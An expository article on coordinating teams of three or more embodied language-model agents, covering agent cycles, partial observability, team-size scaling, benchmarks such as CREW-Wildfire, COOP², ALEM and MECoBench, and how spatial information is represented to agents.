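# Coordinating three or more language-model agents in physical and simulated spaces

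## What a team of embodied language-model agents is, and how it has been tested

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads observations and messages and chooses the next action. It is embodied when it has a position and a limited reach in a physical or simulated space, so that acting takes time and a wall, a closed door or a teammate can block it. In a team of embodied agents, several of these programs share one space and one task. They might lay a table in a simulated flat, mine ore in a game world, fight a forest fire or pass boxes between robot arms. Researchers began to build such teams in 2023, mostly with two agents. Teams of three or more are a different problem, partly because there are more agents to coordinate, and larger teams often do worse than smaller ones.

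Language models also work in teams without bodies, for instance to write software or to play Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, in a chat. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) lists what changes when the team moves into a physical space. In the chat games an action is symbolic and always succeeds, while a robot's action takes time and can collide with what other robots are doing. Text-only tests usually let every agent see everything, and they tend to assume that messages arrive complete and in order and that thinking takes no time. Their agents have different roles but the same abilities, whereas robots can differ in what they are physically able to do, so an instruction like "pick up the bread" is useless to a robot arm that cannot reach the bread. Simulators reproduce only some of these difficulties, so two "embodied" tests can be hard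 in different ways.

### Observe, talk, act

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECoBench*, write down the basic cycle of an embodied team in a form that fits most other systems with small changes. Take three agents in a simulated flat whose goal is to lay the table. At each step, every agent receives a view of its surroundings and composes a message (or decides to stay silent). Then it reads the messages and picks an action. The simulator carries out the chosen actions, and each agent learns whether its own worked. The cycle repeats until the table is laid or the steps run out. In functions:

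message = P(observation, own past actions, recent dialogue, memory, goal, prior information)

action = π(observation, this step's messages, own past actions, memory, goal, prior information, list of allowed actions)

P is the communication protocol, the rule for who speaks to whom and when. π is the usual symbol for a policy, which is whatever turns an agent's information into a choice. "Prior information" is what the agents know at the start, in this case what the target objects look like and where they may be.

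The lists of inputs are long because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. For information from step 12 to be available at step 13, the surrounding program has to write it into the prompt again. Programs differ in how much they include. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) builds a fresh prompt at every step from the last eight observations and actions, teammates' recent messages and a private scratchpad where the agent can leave notes for later steps. In this set-up, an agent that doesn't write down a promise to a teammate may later have no record of it.

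In the two functions, an agent's action depends on what the others have said but not on what they are choosing at the same moment, so a team can fail to coordinate even after talking. Suppose two agents both announce that they will fetch the last mug. After reading each other's messages, both may give way or both may go. Another round of messages can settle the matter, but only if the protocol allows one before they act. In the household simulator of Liu and colleagues, if several agents grab the same object in the same step, the program picks one at random to succeed and the others stand idle.

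Teams also differ in who makes the decisions in this cycle. In central planning, one model assigns actions to every agent. In peer planning, each agent decides for itself after exchanging messages with the others. In hybrid planning, a central model and the agents' own models both influence the plan.

### Two layers

In most systems, the language model picks a high-level action, such as going to the kitchen to fetch a mug, and ordinary code carries it out as a series of primitive actions. A primitive action is the smallest move the environment accepts, such as one step north or one grasp.

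*CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) uses language models to control agents such as firefighters and drones in a simulated forest fire. The planning model writes an instruction in words, such as to move to coordinates (500, 500). Another call to a language model turns the instruction into a short numerical code, 1 for "move" followed by the two coordinates. An ordinary function then steers the agent there, over as many simulation steps as the journey takes. A firefighter has seven such functions, including cutting trees, spraying water and picking up a civilian, while a drone can only fly to a location. To give the planner information about its surroundings, a program turns the raw sensor data into a map made of text characters, and a language model summarises the map in a paragraph.

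In the household simulator, the awkward part of translating an agent's text into actions is identifying which object it means. The agent may write that it wants to grab the purple book, but the simulator requires the number assigned to that object. Liu and colleagues use a decoder that compares the description with the visible objects, using their outlines in the image and their stored properties. An agent can therefore plan well and still fail because the decoder selected the wrong object or found no match.

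*COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) names the layers and tracks time separately in each. In the cognitive layer, agents reason, exchange messages and revise plans. In the primitive layer, the world advances one joint action at a time, where a joint action combines all agents' primitive actions at one time step. A single high-level action becomes a sequence of primitive actions whose length can't be known in advance, since the route may be blocked or the target may be gone by the time the agent arrives. *COOP²* therefore treats both the sequence and its end time as random.

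At any moment, an agent in their scheme is in one of four stages: reasoning, waiting for teammates to commit to a plan, executing its own plan, or handling an interruption. An incoming message interrupts an agent that is waiting or executing, and the agent then decides whether to resume its old plan or make a new one. The world advances only when every agent has a plan to execute. A lone agent needs only the reasoning and executing stages. Once it has a teammate, it may also have to wait, so one agent that reasons slowly can delay the whole team, and each added agent is another possible source of delay.

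Not all systems use two layers. The agents of Tessera and colleagues choose one primitive action at every step, from a set of 60, and must navigate around trees and water themselves. A low score there can result from poor navigation as well as poor teamwork. When code handles movement, poor navigation is mostly ruled out as a cause. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023) take an intermediate approach in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*. Their models also choose one action per robot per time step, but the actions are coarser (an arm moves a box to the next cell in a single action). Before any robot moves, a rule-based checker looks for actions that are not on the list of available ones and sends any plan containing them back for correction.

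### Partial observability

Each agent usually sees only part of the space and must learn the rest by moving or from messages. The standard mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable stochastic game. Tessera and colleagues define it through seven ingredients:

- a set I of n agents;
- a set S of states, where a state is a complete description of the world at one moment;
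- for each agent i, a set Aⁱ of actions, which together make up the joint actions A = A¹ × … × Aⁿ;
- for each agent, a set Oⁱ of possible observations;
- for each agent, a function Ωⁱ that says what the agent observes in a given state;
- a transition function T that takes a state and a joint action and returns probabilities for the next state;
- for each agent, a reward Rⁱ that depends on the state, the joint action and the state that follows.

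In the flat, the state includes the position of every fork, but the agent in the bedroom observes only the bedroom. Suppose the last clean glass is either in the fridge or in the dishwasher. Those are two different states, but the agent's observation is the same in both, so it can't work out from that observation where the glass is. It can go and look, ask a teammate, or remember having seen the glass earlier, which is why the agents need memory and messages.

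The game is "stochastic" because the same joint action can lead to different outcomes under T. Since T takes the joint action, what one agent achieves may depend on what the others do at the same step. For example, pushing a heavy block has no effect unless enough teammates push too. It is a "game" because each agent can have its own reward, and a fully cooperative team is the special case in which all the rewards are the same. None of the seven ingredients is specifically for messages, but one can treat sending a message as part of an agent's action and reading it as part of what the teammates observe next.

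Some multi-robot tests leave out partial observability. Chen and colleagues assume that every model has full information about the environment and each robot's abilities, with one exception described below. Their models still have to agree on a plan and keep the robots from colliding, but they rarely have to find anything out. Results from such a setting do not carry over directly to agents that must first discover where things are.

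### What a third agent adds

A team of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two agents form 1 pair, three form 3 and six form 15. The agents in any pair can collide, misunderstand each other or do the same job twice. If every agent broadcasts one message per round and reads all the others, the team does n(n − 1) readings per round, which is 2, 6 and 30 for teams of two, three and six.

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can move north, south, east or west or stay put, a team of n agents has 5ⁿ joint actions, which is 25 for two agents, 125 for three and 15,625 for six. With Tessera and colleagues' 60 primitive actions, a team of three has 216,000 joint actions per step. Chen and colleagues make the same general point about robots, and add that the ways one action can depend on another also grow exponentially.

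In principle, a central planner must choose among all the team's joint actions. An agent that plans for itself chooses among only five moves, but if it accounts for its teammates' moves, it has 5 possibilities to consider in a pair, 25 in a trio and 3,125 in a team of six. Most of these combinations make no practical difference, because agents in separate rooms can ignore each other's steps. They matter where agents meet, such as in a doorway, at the fridge or around a heavy block. How often agents meet depends on the task and the floor plan, so the exponential count is an upper limit on the difficulty and a poor estimate of how hard a typical step is.

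Other changes are qualitative, and a count of actions does not capture them well. One such change is the appearance of subgroups. A job that needs two agents occupies all of a pair but only part of a larger team, so somebody has to choose which two agents will do it. There are 3 possible choices in a team of three and 15 in a team of six. The remaining agents should be doing something else. If two of these jobs are open at once, a team of three can staff only one at a time, and the third agent may go to the other job and wait there for a partner who is still busy.

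With three or more agents, a message can also be about a teammate that is neither its sender nor its reader. For example, the first agent can tell the second where the third is going. That report may be out of date, perhaps because the third agent has since changed its plan. The second agent has to judge how far to rely on the report, even though it can't see the third agent and, in some set-ups, can't ask it.

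Agents in larger teams must also choose whom to help. An agent with one teammate either helps that teammate or carries on alone, but an agent with two stuck teammates has to pick one, and another agent that sees the same situation may pick the same one. Handovers raise a similar problem. From here on, a handover is a task that one agent starts and another must finish, often within a time window. The finisher is obvious in a pair, but in a trio either of the other two agents could finish the task, and each may assume that the other will.

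A larger team does not necessarily do worse. Six agents can search six rooms at once, and two agents cannot do a job that needs three agents working at once. But a test with two agents cannot show how a system chooses partners, relays news about third parties or divides help among teammates, because a pair never has to do any of these.

### The first demonstrations, and the team sizes that followed

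Later work often returns to two small demonstrations from 2023. One of them, CoELA, by Hongxin Zhang and colleagues, put two agents in a simulated household, each with its own language model and each able to write to the other. Liu and colleagues' comparison of test environments lists it with 44 test cases, in all of which the two agents could work on separate parts of the job. In a later re-implementation by Hyun and colleagues, the agent first drafts a message and then chooses between sending it and taking a physical action. Sending a message therefore uses a turn, which gives the agent some reason to keep quiet when it has nothing useful to add.

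RoCo, by Zhao Mandi, Shreeya Jain and Shuran Song, took a similar approach with two or three robot arms on six tasks. Each arm had its own language model, and the models discussed the job in text. In some tasks the arms could work in parallel, while in others they depended on each other. Chen and colleagues describe the early work with two or three robots as giving every robot a model and having the models exchange messages in rounds until they have a plan. Each model's prompt contains the others' messages from the current round and the record of earlier rounds, so it grows with every robot that joins. With two or three robots, the record stays short enough that this hardly matters, and the early demonstrations could not show what would happen with larger teams.

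Some later test environments used larger teams, but most of the increases were small. The team sizes below come from comparisons published by Liu and colleagues and by Hyun and colleagues, except for the last three rows, which come from the experiments' own set-ups. Tessera and colleagues call their game world ALEM.

| Test environment | Setting | Agents per team |
|---|---|---|
| PARTNR | household | 2 |
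| Collab-Overcooked | kitchen game | 2 |
| VillagerBench | Minecraft | 2–3 |
| TeamCraft | Minecraft | 2–4 |
| CuisineWorld | kitchen game | up to 4 |
| MineCollab | Minecraft | 2–5 |
| MECoBench | household | 1–5 |
| COOP² | resource gathering; block pushing | 3 or 6 |
| ALEM | survival game | 3 |
| CREW-Wildfire | forest fire | 3–15 |
| Chen and colleagues | box moving; warehouse | 4–32 |

Such a number may be the size of a team that somebody tested or the number of agents that the software can hold. Hyun and colleagues list their own simulator at more than 2,000 agents, which is its capacity on a desktop computer, but their largest team of language-model agents had 15 members. They list VirtualHome, the household simulator behind MECoBench, at seven agents, while Liu and colleagues stopped at five, partly because the flats have limited space.

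### Five test environments in more detail

Five of the environments that support more than two agents differ enough in design to be worth knowing in detail. They date from 2023 to 2026, and the language models in them span the same years, so comparing two environments also partly means comparing generations of models. None of the five was used to test a model from Anthropic's Claude family.

**Box moving and warehouse (2023).** Chen and colleagues built four planning problems on flat grids. In BoxNet1, robot arms fixed to their cells pass coloured boxes from cell to cell towards matching targets. In BoxNet2, boxes must travel through the corners between cells, and two boxes on one corner count as a collision. In Warehouse, mobile robots fetch boxes along narrow paths, and two robots in the same spot count as a collision. In BoxLift, several robots may have to lift one box together. The models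 see the box's size but not its weight, which is the exception to full knowledge mentioned above. Chen and colleagues ran the two BoxNet problems with 4, 8, 16 and 32 robots and the other two with 4, 6, 8 and 10, with ten trials for each number. They used the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. A trial fails if there is a collision, the plan takes too many steps, the models never agree, or their dialogue becomes too long for the prompt.

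In **CREW-Wildfire** (2025), Hyun and colleagues simulate a fire that spreads according to slope, wind, moisture and vegetation across a randomly generated landscape. Firefighters cut trees, spray water and carry civilians. Bulldozers clear vegetation quickly but can't put out fires or rescue anyone. Drones only observe, and helicopters transport firefighters and drop water. The twelve levels range from three firefighters cutting marked trees to fifteen agents of all four types finding a fire, suppressing it and saving civilians on a map 200 cells wide. Hyun and colleagues compared four published team designs, including CoELA, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They made 410 runs, with three to ten random starts for each combination of design and level. Using one model makes the designs easier to compare, but the results don't show how a stronger model would perform.

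**COOP²** (Yang and colleagues, 2026), first posted as EmCoop, tests teams of three or six agents in two grid worlds. In MA-Crafter, agents gather resources and craft tools, and rarer resources require better tools and more agents collecting together. In CUBE, agents push weighted blocks into a goal area. A block of weight three moves only if three agents push along the same side at the same time step, which makes this a simultaneous task, one that succeeds only if several agents act at once. All agents in a team used the same model, either GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini or Llama-4-Scout (an open model from Meta). Yang and colleagues tested every team size and model under three arrangements, with five runs per setting: no communication, a leader who directs the others, and a chain in which agents speak in a fixed order. An episode ends when it reaches a limit on steps or on real time, so thinking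 and talking use up time in which the team could be collecting.

**ALEM** (Tessera and colleagues, 2026) puts a forager, a miner and a warrior into a nine-level survival game, where they explore, trade, craft and fight. Some targets require two or all three agents to act in the same step, and others require a handover, which the second agent must complete within a time window. A parameter, α, sets how strict the coordination is without changing the map. The handover window is 9 to 17 steps on the easy setting (α = 0.3) and 3 to 6 on the hard setting (α = 0.9). Agents always succeed at their own trade and succeed at another's with probability 1 − α, which is 70% on easy and 10% on hard. They see the world only as text. Tessera and colleagues tested thirteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, first in teams of three copies of the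 same model and then in a few mixed teams. They compared these with agents trained by reinforcement learning, a hand-written program with access to the full game state, and one human team made up of three of the paper's authors.

**MECoBench** (Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 96 household tasks, such as washing dishes or setting up a games table, each with two to seven objects to put in place. Every task has a parallel version, in which all agents may enter all rooms, and a sequential version, in which each agent must stay in its own zone and objects have to be passed across the boundary. The agents see four simulated camera images per step, facing front, back, left and right. Liu and colleagues tested fifteen models that accept images, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a range of open models. (They call one of the models GPT-5-mini but give its identifier as gpt-5.4-mini, so its results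 may belong to the newer model.) Teams of up to five worked on the parallel tasks, and the main sequential tests used two agents. The step budget, or number of actions allowed, is shared by the whole team. With the standard 60 steps on a parallel task, a single agent may act 60 times, each of two agents 30 times, and each of five only 12 times. A larger team therefore gets no extra actions and can do better only by using the same number more effectively, for instance because one agent is already near the right cupboard. If every agent had 60 steps, five agents would have 300 between them, and a higher success rate (the share of trials in which the team completes the whole task) would be much weaker evidence of cooperation.

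## Working out what the task requires of the team

Most team jobs include some tasks that one agent can do alone and others that it can't. In the resource-gathering world of Yang and colleagues, any agent can chop wood by itself at any time. Getting a diamond takes three agents, each carrying an iron pickaxe, standing beside the same stone and acting at the same step. Anyone designing a team therefore has to break the job into tasks and work out what must be true for each one to succeed. Yang and colleagues group these conditions into four requirements: the agents must be in the right place, they must act at the right time, enough of them must be able to do the work, and any earlier steps the task depends on must already be done.

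In its general form, each requirement is a probability:

Pr(requirement c holds for task g at step t | state of g, abilities of the agents working on g)

In the two grid worlds, a program can check every condition directly after the agents act, so each is either true or false at a given step.

### The four requirements

An agent i is in the right place for task g when

distance(position of i, position of g) ≤ d

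For resources, d is one grid step, so the agent has to stand directly beside the ore. Yang and colleagues treat each side of a block as a separate task, so the agent has to touch that particular side. If two agents stand on the left of a block of weight three and a third stands above it, all three are touching the block but can't move it.

The timing condition concerns the primitive action:

action of i at step t = collect(g), or push(g) for a block

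An agent that pushed one step earlier and then stopped contributes nothing.

The third requirement brings in a number, p(g), which is how many participants the task needs. Write N(c) for the number of agents that meet condition c at step t. The task succeeds when

N(in place) ≥ p(g), N(acting) ≥ p(g) and N(able) ≥ p(g)

In the resource world, an agent is "able" if it carries the right tool, while in block pushing every agent is able. Read literally, the formula would let different agents satisfy the three counts, so one agent's pickaxe could make up for another's lack of one. The game's written rules are stricter and require every participant to have the tool, stand close enough and act.

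| Resource | Agents needed | Tool each must carry | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 1 | none | 1 |
| Stone | 1 | wood pickaxe | 10 |
| Coal | 2 | wood pickaxe | 25 |
| Iron | 3 | stone pickaxe | 25 |
| Diamond | 3 | iron pickaxe | 80 |

The number of agents needed can also change during the job. A block of weight two normally takes two agents, but if a block of weight one sits directly in front of it, the two blocks move as a chain and take three. If a block of weight three sits there instead, the chain takes five, and a team of three has to push the front block out of the way from another side first.

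Prerequisites are easiest to find by working backwards. Before three agents can collect a diamond, each needs an iron pickaxe, which takes one wood, one coal and one iron to make and requires a furnace built from four stones. Collecting iron requires three agents with stone pickaxes, which need wood, stone and a table to make. Collecting coal requires two agents with wood pickaxes. The joint action of collecting a diamond therefore depends on a good deal of solo work and at least two earlier meetings. A single agent that has fallen behind on tools blocks both the iron and the diamond in a team of three, but a team of six can go on without it.

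### Splitting the work, passing it along, doing it together

A quick test is to imagine one agent doing the task alone. If it would still finish, only later, the work can be split, as with chopping wood or searching a flat for cutlery. If it would get stuck at a boundary it can't cross or a step it can't perform, agents have to pass the work along, as fixed robot arms do when they move boxes from cell to cell. If it would fail even in the right spot with the right tool, the task needs joint effort, as with moving a block too heavy for one agent.

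The three kinds of work can fail in different ways. When the work is split, two agents may do the same piece. When it is passed from one agent to another, it can stall because no agent picks it up. When agents must act together, a single late agent is enough to spoil the attempt.

ALEM, the survival game built by Tessera and colleagues, ranks such demands by how tightly one agent's action depends on another's. The loosest involve specialized roles and sharing materials. A warrior can try to make a pickaxe but is worse at it than the miner, and agents can ask each other for materials and hand them over at any distance, all without fixed timing. Some targets are slightly tighter, because one agent may attempt them alone but they give a bonus if two or three attempt them together. The next level is handovers, where one agent takes over from another in mining a block or constructing a building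 such as a shelter. If nobody finishes a building in time, the site reverts and the game refunds the materials. The tightest demands are strict simultaneous tasks, where a lone attempt always fails. For example, to make better equipment from diamonds, two agents have to craft the same item at the same forge in the same step.

The difficulty parameter α tightens several of these links at once. The formulas for the shortest and longest handover window are

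shortest = max(3, ⌈12(1 − α)⌉), longest = max(6, ⌈24(1 − α)⌉)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. On the medium setting (α = 0.6) that gives 5 to 10 steps. On the hard setting (α = 0.9) the formulas would give only 2 and 3 steps without the built-in minimums of 3 and 6. A lone attempt at one of the bonus targets fails with probability α, so 30% of the time on easy and 90% on hard. The trades tighten too. An agent working outside its trade needs 1.4 attempts on average on easy, 2.5 on medium and 10 on hard. At 10 attempts, finding the miner is usually quicker, and what was a mild preference has become something close to a real dependence. The chance that a target carries a coordination rule at all stays at 25% on every setting.

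Shortening the time window for a handover can make an agent that nearly always succeeds fail about half the time, even if it moves in the same way. Suppose the agent that should finish the handover has a 20% chance of arriving at each step. The probability that it arrives is 0.98 within 17 steps, 0.87 within 9, 0.74 within 6, and 0.49 within 3.

### How readiness multiplies

A strict simultaneous task has no window, so the number of participants matters much more. Agents reliable enough for a pair may be far too unreliable for a team of six. Suppose each agent is in position and on time with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all n are ready is 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.64 for two agents, 0.51 for three and 0.26 for six. For all six to be ready with probability 0.8, each agent would have to be ready with probability 0.96.

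Real teams can violate the independence assumption in either direction, though. Copies of the same model that read the same map tend to succeed or get lost together. If each agent were ready with probability 0.8 and all were always ready or unready together, the team would succeed with probability 0.8 at any size. When three agents must pass through one doorway, one agent's arrival can delay another. Such negative dependence makes the team less likely to succeed than independence would. In the worst case, with the same individual readiness, the team's probability of success is 0.6 for two agents, 0.4 for three and zero for five or more.

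The table below shows two milder departures. In the "shared causes" column, a common cause decides readiness for all agents half the time, and the agents are independent the other half. In the "waiting" column, agents are independent, but those that are ready hold their position for one more step while the others try again, with a 0.8 chance of becoming ready.

| Agents needed | Independent, one attempt | Shared causes half the time | Ready agents wait one step |
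|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Waiting helps a great deal. With one further step, six agents reach 0.95, but this gain depends on the ready agents staying put. If all six wander off after a failed attempt and start again, two attempts give only 0.46. Block pushing makes waiting easy, because a push that lacks support leaves everyone where they were, and an early agent can keep pushing until the others join. In a fire or a fight, agents may be unable to stand still. Ready agents also do no other work while they wait.

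Spare agents can also help, if the space has room for them. If a task needs any three agents and four are trying, the chance that at least three are ready is 0.82, compared with 0.51 when only three are trying. With six trying, it is 0.98. A team of six can therefore be the best or the worst case in this calculation, depending on whether the task needs only three of them or all six. Spares do little when agents fail for a shared reason, such as a wrong map that misleads them all.

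### Which requirements fail in COOP²

Yang and colleagues measured how far teams fell short of each requirement. Whenever at least one agent attempts a task, the program gives each requirement a satisfaction score s and records a violation of

1 − min(s, 1)

It then averages over all attempts. Presumably, s is the number of agents meeting the requirement divided by the number needed. If two of the three agents needed for an attempt on iron are in place, the place violation is then 0.33. Many small shortfalls can produce the same average as a few complete ones, so an average of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of attempts failed.

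In the resource world, GPT-5.4's place violations ranged from 0.25 to 0.47 across two team sizes and three communication arrangements. Its timing violations never exceeded 0.04, and its prerequisite violations ranged from 0 to 0.24, with the highest values when agents could not communicate. Judging by these figures, the agents mostly knew what to collect and acted at the same step, but too few of them stood next to the resource.

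Yang and colleagues conclude that getting agents into position is a problem largely separate from reasoning about tools and abilities. That may be right, but the weaker models' results complicate it. GPT-5.4-mini had place violation rates of only 0.05 to 0.13, and Llama-4-Scout had rates of 0.04 to 0.18. The smaller models are unlikely to be better at finding their way, so the difference more likely comes from what they attempted. They spent much of their time on wood, which requires only one agent beside one tree, while GPT-5.4 moved on to resources that need several agents at once. With three agents and no communication, GPT-5.4 scored 809 points on average, GPT-5.4-mini 147 and Llama-4-Scout 30. A team can keep its violation rate low by avoiding difficult tasks, so the rates can only be interpreted alongside a list of what the team attempted.

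GPT-5.4-mini was weak at meeting prerequisites. Its three-agent teams scored 0.23 for prerequisite violations without communication and 0.57 with a leader. In the recorded runs, the leader sometimes sent agents to collect resources they had no tool for, and the agents followed those instructions, which may explain the higher figure.

The low timing figures also call for caution, because an attempt starts when an agent acts, so wood and stone, which need only one agent, meet the timing requirement automatically. In block pushing, where six of the nine blocks need two or three agents, GPT-5.4's timing violations were 0.33 to 0.55 and its place violations were 0.21 to 0.46. Prerequisite violations were zero because pushing requires no tools. Yang and colleagues give no spread for the block-pushing results and illustrate them with single runs, so the exact values are not very reliable. Still,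 the gap between 0.04 and 0.33 is large enough to rule out the general conclusion that language-model agents are good at timing and bad at positioning, and someone planning a lifting task should expect trouble with both.

### What ALEM's scores add

Unlike COOP², which measures shortfalls, ALEM measures reward. Each of the game's 93 achievements earns reward once per episode if any agent unlocks it. Tessera and colleagues divide a team's total by the maximum available, separately for ordinary achievements (217 points) and for those that involve coordination (159 points). A team that manages one three-agent tree in an episode gets the same credit as a team that manages twenty. The scores therefore reflect the range of things a team can do much more than how reliably it does them.

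The thirteen models averaged about 6% of the maximum. Handovers were easier than strict simultaneous tasks, which is consistent with the window calculation above. On the simultaneous tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro collected 18% of the available reward, and the next best models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B, collected 9%. Construction was harder still. For example, a beacon takes three iron and two coal, so the team has to make two kinds of pickaxe in turn before it can begin, and then meet at the site. Gemini earned 7% of the construction reward, and no other model earned more than 2%.

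The table gives hard-setting scores as percentages of the maximum. GPT-5.4's row is approximate, since it comes from subtracting the other twelve models' scores from the thirteen-model averages.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 12 | about 4 | 8–9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Average of 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
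| Reinforcement learning, 100 million steps | 12.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Hand-written program | 7.3 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
| Human team (one session) | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are close on ordinary tasks, but on coordination Gemini's score is roughly four times as high. Somebody who chose a model for a three-agent team by its solo performance would have seen little difference between them. This contrast between models is better evidence that coordination is a separate skill than a comparison between the two columns would be. The average model actually scores higher on coordination than on ordinary tasks, but the columns have different maximums and different mixtures of easy and hard achievements, so a higher percentage in one of them doesn't mean that its tasks are easier. (Part of Gemini's lead depends on talking.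 Without messages, its coordination score fell to 5.3.)

No team in these tests came near the maximum score, which helps put the 6% in proportion. The hand-written reference program knows the full game state, controls all three players and can simulate the next step before committing to it. Even so, it reached only 31% of the maximum on the easy setting and 11% on the hard setting, where it scored below Gemini. A model's distance from the reference teams is therefore more informative than its distance from 100%.

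The teams trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error inside the game, were good at ordinary tasks on the hard setting after 100 million steps but poor at coordination. After a billion steps, their coordination score had tripled to almost exactly what Gemini scored without any training in ALEM. They earned nothing from construction, though. Tessera and colleagues suggest that a team rarely finds such a long chain of steps by chance, whereas a language model starts with some idea of how mining and building games work. Anyone who wants to test a new team against the trained ones can start from alem-world's open-source *Alem RL Baselines*.

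The comparison with the human team is the most interesting but the least reliable. The three authors shared a keyboard, read the same rules as the models and talked freely. They played two sessions, each far short of the 10,000 steps an episode can last. The session on easy ended after 478 steps, when all three players had died, and they stopped the one on hard after 455 steps with everyone alive. On hard, they were well ahead of Gemini on ordinary tasks but only slightly ahead on coordination, at 18.9% against 17.5%. One session in one world is too little evidence to interpret that small difference. The lead on ordinary tasks is large enough to suggest a real difference, particularly since the humans played so few steps.

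Raising the difficulty barely affected the language models as a group, whose average total was 6.1% on easy and 6.2% on hard. The billion-step reinforcement-learning teams dropped from 21.4% to 15.3%. Tessera and colleagues argue that most of the language-model teams coordinated too rarely for shorter windows and stricter trades to lower their scores much. Anyone who uses α to compare two weak teams may therefore find no difference, even where two stronger teams would differ. All thirteen models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may be more sensitive to the setting.

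Tessera and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B in four versions of the same world to find out how much of the difficulty comes from the team requirements and how much from the game itself. They compared scores on ordinary tasks, which an agent can do without help. A single agent scored 12.8%. The score was 11.4% with teammates but no trades or coordination tasks, 10.1% with trades added, and 7.3% in the full game on hard difficulty. Neighbouring scores overlap within their margins of error, so only the drop from the first to the last, a relative decrease of 43%, is reliable.

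A last experiment suggests that the list of task requirements belongs in the agents' prompts as well as in the designer's notes. On the hard setting, Gemma teams that received a full guide to survival and crafting, but nothing about joint tasks, scored 10.1% on ordinary tasks and 0.7% on coordination. Tessera and colleagues then added the rules for joint actions and cues during play, such as how many agents a visible target needs or how many steps remain in a handover. Coordination rose to 8.8% and ordinary tasks fell to 7.3%, which suggests that agents who know about joint tasks will spend time on them that they would otherwise have spent on their own work. The agents could exchange messages in both versions, so the gain in coordination didn't come from adding communication. The experiment covers a single model, and it can't separate the effects of the rules and the cues because they were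 added together.

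## Giving each agent a usable picture of the space

An agent can know that three teammates must stand beside the same diamond and still fail because it can't work out where the diamond is. A language model perceives the space only through text and, in many cases, images. The designer therefore has to represent walls, objects and teammates as text or images, and every way of doing this loses some information.

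### Six ways to show the same place

Suppose an agent is looking for a mug that is on a bedroom desk. The designer could give the agent the mug's coordinates, a floor plan drawn in text characters, a list of rooms and the doors between them, a written summary, or camera images. The designer could also add reports from a sensor that isn't part of any agent, such as a camera on the bedroom ceiling.

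| Format | Keeps | Loses | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | exact positions and distances | routes, unless the model works them out | grows with the number of cells or objects listed |
| Text grid | layout, one fact per cell | any second fact about a cell | grows with the area |
| Rooms and connections | which rooms lead where | distances and positions inside rooms | grows with rooms plus connections |
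| Written summary | what its writer considered important | everything else | roughly constant |
| Camera images | appearance and arrangement | whatever is hidden or too small | constant per view |
| Outside sensors | places where no agent is | whatever the sensor misses or misreads | grows with sensors and events |

Doubling the width and depth of a map quadruples its text grid. A square map 200 cells wide, the size of the hardest CREW-Wildfire level, takes 40,000 characters. A list of rooms and their connections doesn't grow if the rooms get larger. For 100 rooms with the fewest possible connections, it has 199 entries (100 rooms and 99 connections). Showing each agent only its surroundings keeps the text short on any map, but the agent then has to remember everything outside that view. Every agent reads its own picture at every step, so the total text grows with the size of the team. If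 the agents also read all their teammates' pictures, the total grows roughly with the square of the team size, as it does with messages.

Models also read some formats better than others. Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, gave three models small mazes in four formats: sentences, a list of open-cell coordinates, a text grid and an image. The models did best with the coordinates and far worse with the image. *GROKE* (2026) reports a similar comparison for street maps. On a measure of how closely the model's route matched the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.643 with structured data in labelled fields, 0.633 with plain text and only 0.169 with a text grid.

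One likely reason is that a text grid puts vertical neighbours far apart. In a grid 21 cells wide with commas between cells, the character for the cell directly to the south comes about 42 characters later. The grid in *GROKE* also rounded every street to north, east, south or west, which may explain some of its low score.

Newer models can navigate grids, at least when they move one cell at a time. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine models on steering a simulated robot across a 19-by-21 grid. Each step revealed a 5-by-5 window of cells. The models trained to reason at length, including GPT-5, reliably reached the goal on all three layouts, though not by the shortest route. They saw an updated map after every move, whereas the models in the maze comparison had to write out the whole route in advance.

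### From map data to a paragraph in CREW-Wildfire

Hyun and colleagues combine several formats in their forest-fire simulator. They illustrate the conversion with an agent standing at (43, 103):

1. The simulator produces a record for each cell in view, with its location, its number of trees, whether civilians are there, and a status such as "burnable". The example has about 400 records.
2. A program replaces each record with one character, such as 0 to 3 for the density of trees, f for fire, w for water and C for a civilian. A dash marks a cell that nobody has revealed yet. The characters form a square 21 cells wide with the agent in the middle.
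3. A language model receives the square, a legend, the agent's position and the range of coordinates. The prompt asks it to describe the surroundings in general directions, and to find the exact locations of fires, civilians and water by counting cells.
4. The planning model receives the resulting paragraph.

The second step can't miscount, but it discards information. A cell marked C no longer shows how many trees it has. The legend has no symbols for slope or wind, which affect where the fire goes next, so an agent can't predict the spread from this map alone.

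A language model can introduce mistakes in the third step. In the example, the top left cell is (33, 93), and one civilian is 15 columns to the right and 18 rows down, so the correct location is (33 + 15, 93 + 18) = (48, 111). The model gets this location and those of the other three civilians right. If it had miscounted by one column, the paragraph would have been worded just as confidently, and a firefighter would have gone to the wrong cell.

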